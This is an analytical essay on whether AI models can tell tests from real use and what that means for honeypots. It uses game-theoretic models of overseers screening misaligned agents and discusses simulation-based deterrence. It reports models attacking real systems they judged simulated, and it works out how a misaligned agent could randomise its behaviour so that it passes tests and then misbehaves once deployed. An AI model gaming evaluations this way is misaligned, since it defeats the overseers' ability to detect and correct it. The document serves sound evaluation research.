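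Some of the model's reasons for calling the volunteer simulated carry no evidence. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the volunteer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file provides about 0 bits of evidence. All of the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured a simulation. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

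They acknowledge that this is uncertain, because most of their evidence is what the model wrote, which nobody can check against what it believed, and because they lacked details of its training. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these reruns because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

In a broader evaluation, the researchers created 100 simulated security exercises and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 tried this in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have been less careful than it would be on the real internet.

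Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an *alignment* test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. The researchers can't tell whether these models are better aligned or only better at recognising this kind of test.

A model probably has less reason to hold back if it suspects that its victims are simulated, and more if it suspects that somebody is assessing its alignment. A single number for "credence in a test" would combine these two suspicions and might predict neither kind of behaviour.

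### Varying the share of tests

The most direct way to look for a prior is to draw from the same set of transcripts and vary the share that are tests. The comparisons above keep that share fixed, at 55% in *EvalDetectBench*.

The mix also affects calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the transcripts it calls 80% likely to be tests are tests. If a transcript contains 2 bits of evidence for a test, the right credence is 83% when 55% of transcripts are tests, but 0.4% when one in a thousand is. A model that is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark could therefore be far too confident in deployment that it is being tested.

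Nayan and colleagues measured calibration error, among other things. They report that when an explicit statement about being tested was added, instruction-trained models tended to rely on it too much and lose calibration. This finding is about how models use a cue, so we can't infer from it what they would have believed without one.

A test of the prior itself would need inputs with no clues about whether they are tests. Evaluators could replay real sessions word for word up to the point where the model has to decide. They couldn't rewrite anything, because *EvalDetectBench* found that traces of the original writer's style remained even after another model regenerated up to nine of the last messages. With exact copies, the model's correct credence that it is being tested is the share of such inputs it sees that are replays.

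Evaluators would also need a way to infer the model's credence from its choices, preferably in a harmless task so that safety training doesn't interfere. For example, the coding model might have to send a file through one of two clean-up scripts, one designed for staged files and the other for ordinary ones. If mishandling an ordinary file is nine times as bad as mishandling a staged one, the model should choose the script for staged files only when it is more than 90% sure that the file is staged. Evaluators could vary this ratio and estimate the credence from the point at which the model switches scripts.

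### Telling the priors apart

If developers trained copies of the model on different shares of staged files and each copy's credence followed its own share, that would show that the credence comes from data. It wouldn't rule out a length-only or speed prior, because a reasoner with either one would also learn the frequencies from enough examples. The choice of prior affects the credence when the data are inconclusive.

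Researchers could create that situation with pairs of small programs that print the same output. The model would learn how both programs work and see them equally often, but never find out which one had produced a particular output. It would then have to bet on one of them. Across many pairs, the researchers would vary the programs' lengths and running times separately and measure how the odds change:

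| Prior | Each extra bit of length | Each doubling of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Length-only | −1 bit | 0 |
| S_Kt | −1 bit | −1 bit |
| S_Fast | −2 bits | −1 bit |
| Learned frequencies only | 0 | 0 |

A model that relied only on learned frequencies would favor neither program in a pair, because it had seen both equally often.

The experiment would be hard to do well. A program's length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can easily outweigh a small difference in length between two programs. Using much longer programs wouldn't solve the problem, because no practical experiment can distinguish odds of 2^100 from odds of 2^200. Repeating the experiment in several languages would help, as would giving the programs random names so that the model couldn't favour one because its name sounded familiar. A preference for short programs might also only reflect the training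 text, which is full of advice to choose the simplest explanation.

A second experiment would directly examine the model's belief that it is being tested. Developers could train two copies of the coding model on the same sessions, each followed by a label marking it as staged or not. In one copy's data, 1% of the sessions would be labelled staged, and in the other's, 99%. If the copies had learned these frequencies, their log odds that a new session without clues was staged would differ by about 13 bits. The developers would then tell both copies the true share of staged sessions in the coming month. If both copies' probabilities moved to that share, they would be counting runs, as an ideal reasoner with the length-only prior roughly does. If their probabilities stayed far apart, each copy would be relying on a base rate left over from training.

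They might also stay apart because they didn't believe the announcement, which wouldn't be unreasonable. Mythos 5's instructions said it had no internet access.

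## What this means for honeypots

A misaligned coding model that finds the production password has to weigh two possibilities. If a careless engineer left it there, using it gets the model something it wants, worth b. If evaluators planted it, using it costs the model c, because they may retrain or shelve it. Leaving the password alone is worth nothing either way. If the model's credence that the situation is real is d, it expects to gain d × b and lose (1 − d) × c, so it takes the bait when

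d > c / (b + c)

Equivalently, the odds of real use must exceed c to b. If the model has four times as much to lose as to gain, the threshold is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 (2 bits). A model that starts at odds of 8 to 1 in favour of real use (3 bits) will use the password. If its prior were 2 bits closer to a test, its credence in real use would be 67%, and it would not use the password.

The priors in earlier sections differ by far more than 2 bits. A model that counted its runs and put the probability of a test at 0.1% would take the bait unless it stood to lose about 1,000 times as much as it could gain. A model with a learned base rate of 90% would take it only if it stood to gain more than nine times as much as it could lose. The odds these models give to a test differ by about 13 bits, even though the models could have the same goals.

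In a perfect honeypot, the model sees what it would see in real use, so it makes the same choice in both. If d is above the threshold, a misaligned model fails the honeypot and its overseers find out. If d is below the threshold, a misaligned model passes every honeypot, as an aligned model would, so passing is no evidence of alignment. But the misaligned model also leaves real passwords alone. A strong belief that they are being tested therefore makes misaligned models harder to find with honeypots, but also makes them behave better in deployment.

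Honeypots can still predict behaviour when they reveal nothing about goals. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) treats evaluation and deployment as two values of a hidden variable with a fixed prior, which the agent tries to infer from everything it observes. Whatever that prior is, an agent that gets the same mix of inputs in both settings will misbehave equally often in both. If no event is more than one percentage point likelier in one setting than in the other, the two rates of misbehaviour can't differ by more than one point either. (One point is still 100 cases in 10,000 uses.)

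The prediction holds only while the model's beliefs and the stakes stay the same. A model that is 90% sure it is being tested will pass every honeypot in which b is less than 9 times c, then act on a real opportunity in which b is 10 times c. Later training on real sessions could also correct the model's base rate by 13 bits, and the model would then start to misbehave even though its goals hadn't changed.

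### A game with no memory

So far c has been a fixed number. But what a model loses by failing a test depends on what it would do if it passed, since a model that always behaves well in deployment may have little to gain from getting there. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, turn this into a game. An overseer decides whether to deploy an agent, which is misaligned with probability π. Whenever the agent acts, it chooses a good or a bad action. The payoffs are:

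| | Overseer | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action in deployment | G | G | −1 |
| Bad action in deployment | −1 | −1 | R |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G is the overseer's benefit from a good action relative to the harm from a bad one, and R is the misaligned agent's benefit from a bad action relative to its loss from a good one. Both are positive. Chen and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that this agent would rather not be deployed than behave well in deployment.

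The overseer first runs N tests, each identical to the real task, and resets the agent's memory after each one. The agent knows N and the overseer's rule for deployment, but not whether the current run is a test or the real task. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Because every run looks the same, the agent can only choose a single probability p of taking the good action and use it every time.

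Suppose the overseer deploys only agents that choose the good action in all N tests. An aligned agent always does. A misaligned agent passes with probability p^N and then expects R − (R + 1)p from deployment, so it maximises

p^N × [R − (R + 1)p]

The best choice is

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The agent takes the good action with probability p. If p were 0, it would never reach deployment, and if p were 1, it would reach deployment but always act in a way it dislikes. It therefore chooses a value in between and risks misbehaving in a test, where the overseer can catch it. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. If the agent reaches deployment, it still takes the good action with probability p, which they call the disciplining effect.

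With G = R = 1, the formula gives:

| Tests | Good action in each run | Passes every test | Evidence of alignment from passing | Reaches deployment and misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 2 bits | 19% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.2 bits | 3.3% |
| 9 | 45% | 0.08% | 10.4 bits | 0.04% |

More tests make the agent behave better in each run, but they also give it more chances to fail, and the second effect is always stronger.

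The threshold rule gives the same answer when c depends on the agent's plan. With one test and p = 25%, every agent takes the test and a quarter of misaligned ones go on to deployment, so by the self-indication assumption the agent's credence in deployment is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. In deployment, the bad action is worth 2 more than the good one. In a test, the bad action forfeits a deployment worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.5/2.5, also 20%. Since the agent's credence equals the threshold, it is willing to randomise.

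Under the self-sampling assumption the credence would be 12.5%, but the agent can still behave as it would under self-indication. Chen and colleagues rely on two earlier results. The first is that an agent using self-indication can stick to the plan it would have chosen beforehand if it also uses causal decision theory, which treats only the present choice as under its control. The second is that an agent using self-sampling can do so if it uses evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence of what the agent does in its other runs. How an agent counts runs may therefore affect its behaviour less than its credence.

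### What the overseer can achieve

Under Proposition 1, an overseer who can commit in advance to a number of tests and a deployment rule can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result by running enough tests. That result depends on G and R. A misaligned agent won't take the good action more than R/(R + 1) of the time, because deployment would then be a loss for it. The overseer gains from deploying an agent that takes the good action more than 1/(G + 1) of the time. If R is at most 1/G, no rate benefits both, and the best the overseer can do is screen out misaligned agents.

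If R is greater than 1/G, even a misaligned agent can be worth deploying. With G = R = 3, the agent will accept having to behave well up to 75% of the time, and the overseer needs it to do so only 25% of the time. The overseer can set a pass mark just under 75% on a long series of tests and promise to deploy every agent that reaches it. A misaligned agent will aim slightly above that mark, so its behaviour in deployment is worth about 2 to the overseer, compared with 3 for an aligned agent.

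Without commitment, screening still works, according to Proposition 2, but disciplining is less effective. If the overseer strictly gained from deploying an agent known to be misaligned, they would deploy it whatever the tests found, and the agent would have no reason to behave. With G = R = 3, there is an equilibrium in which the overseer runs one test, then deploys every agent that passes and a fifth of those that fail. A misaligned agent takes the good action 25% of the time, which makes the overseer indifferent between deploying it and not. In equilibrium, the overseer never does better than they would by deploying only aligned agents.

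An overseer can also keep an agent uncertain without resetting its memory, by drawing the number of tests at random (Proposition 4). If the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, and screening is the overseer's best option, a misaligned agent does best to misbehave immediately, even though there is only a 1% chance that its first run is real. But the overseer has to keep its promise to deploy the agent untested when the draw is 0.

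Proposition 5 shows that this method fails if the overseer can't commit. An agent with full memory knows that a run after the last possible test must be real, and it misbehaves there. An overseer who foresees this learns nothing from the earlier passes, because a misaligned agent would pass those tests too. In equilibrium, the overseer then does no better with tests than by deciding on π alone.

Chen and colleagues leave out what happens after a model fails a test. If the company would replace it with another model that has similar goals, the first model loses less by failing, so the possibility of being tested gives it less reason to behave well.

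### Tests that are partly recognisable

Real tests usually contain some clue that they are tests. In Proposition 3, the agent receives a signal in every run, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. An overseer who can commit can still screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly with enough tests, if every signal the agent could receive has at least some fixed probability ε of appearing in each test. Chen and colleagues call this condition full support in testing.

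If each kind of real input sometimes appears in a test, there is a limit to how strongly a single signal can favour deployment. A signal that appears in 1% of tests can be at most 100 times as likely in real use, so it provides at most 6.6 bits of evidence for deployment. This condition doesn't limit evidence for a test, so many of the tests can still be obvious.

In the proof, a misaligned agent must take the good action at most R/(R + 1) of the time after at least one of the signals, because otherwise deployment would be a loss for it. That signal keeps appearing in tests, so the agent eventually fails one. If ε is 1% and R is 1, the agent misbehaves in at least 0.5% of tests, and its chance of passing 1,000 of them is at most 0.7%. If R is 99, the same argument guarantees misbehaviour in only 0.01% of tests, so the agent could have a 90% chance of passing all 1,000.

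Good clues can make screening very slow even when R is 1. Suppose a noisy signal correctly identifies 90% of tests and 90% of real use. A misaligned agent then has a 12% chance of passing 20 tests. If the signal identifies 99% of tests, the chance rises to 82%. With no signal, it would be less than one in a million. The proposition holds in all three cases, but a company that can run only 20 tests would get very different results.

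Full support fails if real use can contain conclusive proof that it is real, because that proof never appears in a test. An agent that misbehaves only when it has such proof gains from deployment if the proof appears in more than 1/(R + 1) of real tasks. This threshold is half of real tasks for R = 1 and 1% for R = 99. Chen and colleagues show that above this threshold, extra tests no longer bring the overseer close to perfect screening. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't assume more tests always help.

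### When the agent has the wrong odds

All of these results assume that the agent knows how the game works. A real model has to guess how often its developers test it, and its prior may be badly wrong. Suppose the overseer runs nine tests with no clues, but the agent believes in some other number and chooses p accordingly:

| Tests the agent believes in | R = 1: passes all nine | R = 99: passes all nine | R = 99: misbehaves in a real run |
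|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 0.18% | 50.5% |
| 9 (correct) | 0.08% | 35% | 11% |
| 999 | 0.19% | 91% | 1.1% |

Honeypots quickly expose an agent that leans towards believing it is deployed. Leaning towards believing it is being tested makes little difference to the agent with R = 1, because it behaves well at most half the time, whatever it believes about the number of tests.

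Because the agent with R = 99 overestimates the chance that it is being tested, nine passes provide only 0.14 bits of evidence instead of 1.5, and the chance that the overseer deploys the agent if it is misaligned rises from 35% to 91%. The agent also misbehaves a tenth as often in real runs, so the chance that a misaligned agent reaches deployment and misbehaves falls from 3.9% to 1.0%. The mistake therefore benefits the overseer at first. But if the agent later becomes certain that it is in deployment, it will misbehave every time, and the overseer is more likely to have deployed it because of the mistake.

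Some agents behave perfectly under testing and are never caught. If a misaligned agent likes deployment even when it has to behave well, and a bad action is worth ten times as much to it as a good one, nine tests that it can't recognise are enough to make it behave well every time. Kovařík and colleagues consider the borderline case of an agent that is indifferent between behaving well in deployment and not being deployed. With 1,000 tests before 10,000 uses, it behaves badly on about one input in 1,000. It has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes an average of ten security vulnerabilities into customers' code. Ten times as many tests would reduce that to about one vulnerability, but the agent's chance of passing would still be 37%.

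### Using this to design tests

Evaluators can raise or lower a model's credence that it is being tested if the model bases that credence on a count of its runs. If they run 10,000 honeypots instead of 1,000 alongside 10,000 real uses, the correct credence rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2, a shift of 3.3 bits. This works only if the model knows about the extra tests, and a model that relies on a base rate from training may not respond at all.

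Evaluators could announce what share of interactions are tests, but the model may not believe a company that regularly deceives it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* lists honeypots among the falsehoods that cause relatively small problems for a policy of honesty towards AIs. An honest announcement would fit such a policy without revealing which interactions are honeypots.

Evaluators could also try to change the model's beliefs for the duration of a test. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* observes that any behavioural measure of a model that responds to oversight relies on giving it counterfactual beliefs, such as that nobody monitors its actions in some setting. The researchers instil these beliefs by training the model on synthetic documents that state them as fact. A misaligned model that passes ordinary honeypots because it is 90% sure it is being tested might then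 fail, and its overseers would learn something about its goals. If a model still passes, they have to work out whether it is aligned or didn't believe the documents.

Evaluators also have to be able to recognise harm, because honeypots deter only misconduct that evaluators could detect. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action to their model, the one that best serves a misaligned AI's goals without any risk of detection. In this version, the AI never has a reason to behave well, whatever it believes about tests, because it can always choose the undetectable action instead. The password is a good honeypot partly because using it leaves a record.

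An agent's behavior in one kind of test may be poor evidence of its behavior in another. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) extends the game to several test scenarios and several rounds of deployment. An agent may behave perfectly in one scenario because it hopes to reach deployment, and misbehave in another. Overseers can't safely assume that the game is too complicated for the agent. Finding its best strategy in such games is computationally hard in general, and a leading commercial solver failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes, but a simpler method took seven minutes to find a locally optimal strategy for a problem with about four million.

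The numbers in all these models are illustrations. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. Their example is the conclusion that a large enough test set can make harm arbitrarily small, which fails if the AI can be sure it is in deployment or can do harm that nobody detects.

### Could imagined simulators deter an AI?

If belief in tests improves behaviour, an AI powerful enough to take over might spare humanity in case its whole world is a test. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence, our descendants should simulate many civilisations that are about to build AI. When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, our descendants would give it ten planets in the real universe if it leaves the humans alone and, before it is clever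 enough to check whether its world is real, changes its own code so that it never harms them.

An AI that wants as many planets as possible faces the password decision with larger stakes. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is one of these simulations. It should therefore spare us if it thinks it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being in such a simulation. The real loss may come from delay rather than from giving up one planet, because distant galaxies move out of reach every year. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, and expects enough people to contribute that the simulators could give the AI ten times what it lost.

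Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the general idea in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They mainly address a plan, which they have heard from AI researchers, to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations so that it never trusts its surroundings. They expect a superintelligence to see through this because reality has simple laws, contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and reacts in ways that would be hard to fake. For example, if the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion intelligent trades might follow within a day.

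This is a strong argument against simulations that today's developers could build. It is weaker for an AI that has only just become dangerous, since capable models mistook the real internet for a replica in 2026. It also doesn't rule out simulators with the resources of a whole galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI would have no particular reason to think such simulators cared about humans, and that, for all it knew, some alien might be upset if it *didn't* kill the humans.

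Matolcsi's reason is that descendants of a species like ours would want to save people in our position. But the AI needs at least a 1 in 11 chance that such descendants exist, keep the promise and are running its world. In an exchange with Matolcsi, Soares argued that humanity's success or failure may already be nearly settled. If success takes 75 lucky coin flips, or 75 bits, the worlds that succeed couldn't secure a single star for those that fail. Matolcsi thinks the outcome is far less settled, and says any civilisation similar to ours could make the offer. Soares replied that those civilisations would have very many failed worlds to rescue.

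The promise has the same weakness as one from an overseer who can't commit. Wei Dai compared it to a child's vow to spend any fortune they make as an adult on comic books, a vow the adult will ignore. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that had won could run its own simulations to reassure its earlier self that pursuing its goals was safe. Matolcsi doubts that such an AI would offer more than humans who care about saving the Earth, since most of the resources would go to the reward rather than the simulation.

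How seriously an AI takes the possibility that it is in a simulation depends on its prior. A reasoner with the length-only prior might be nearly certain that somebody is simulating it, but have no idea what the simulators want. A model trained on text would probably get the idea from what people have written, and Matolcsi says that giving AIs this evidence was the main reason for publishing the post. The possibility of simulation might restrain some AIs, but it seems far too fragile to rely on, and it wouldn't prevent the takeover itself. Matolcsi agrees that it is not a sure defence and that many people could die while the AI seized power.

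### Mistaking reality for a test

Deterrence assumes that the agent expects to lose something if the situation is a test. Some agents expect to gain. Suppose the coding model doesn't want to hurt real people but does want a high score, and thinks the test rewards breaking into the database. If the password is real, using it does harm that the model weighs at h. If it is staged, using it earns a score worth s. The model uses the password when its credence in a test is greater than

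h / (h + s)

If the model cares four times as much about the harm as about the score, it will use the password only if its credence that it is being tested is above 80%, so it would hold back at 0.1% and go ahead at 90%. The same shift in the prior that restrains a schemer therefore makes this model reckless. Mythos 5 may have been an example of this when it attacked real systems that it called simulated.

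Training models to doubt that their world is real, as in the plan Yudkowsky and Soares describe, could therefore backfire. The doubt would restrain a schemer but make a model with better intentions careless, and developers can't know in advance which kind they have.

Honeypots can catch a careless model, which misbehaves when it thinks the situation is staged and nobody can get hurt. If the model's reasoning shows that belief, evaluators can excuse the misbehavior only if the model almost never thinks the same thing in real use. A model that mistakes 1% of real opportunities to do harm for staged ones will do real harm in about 100 out of every 10,000.

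Developers can also address the cause by ensuring that no training environment rewards an action that would hurt people if the environment were real. The model then has less reason to expect a score for using the password. If it expects none, s is zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so even a model that is 99.9% sure it is being tested would leave the password alone.
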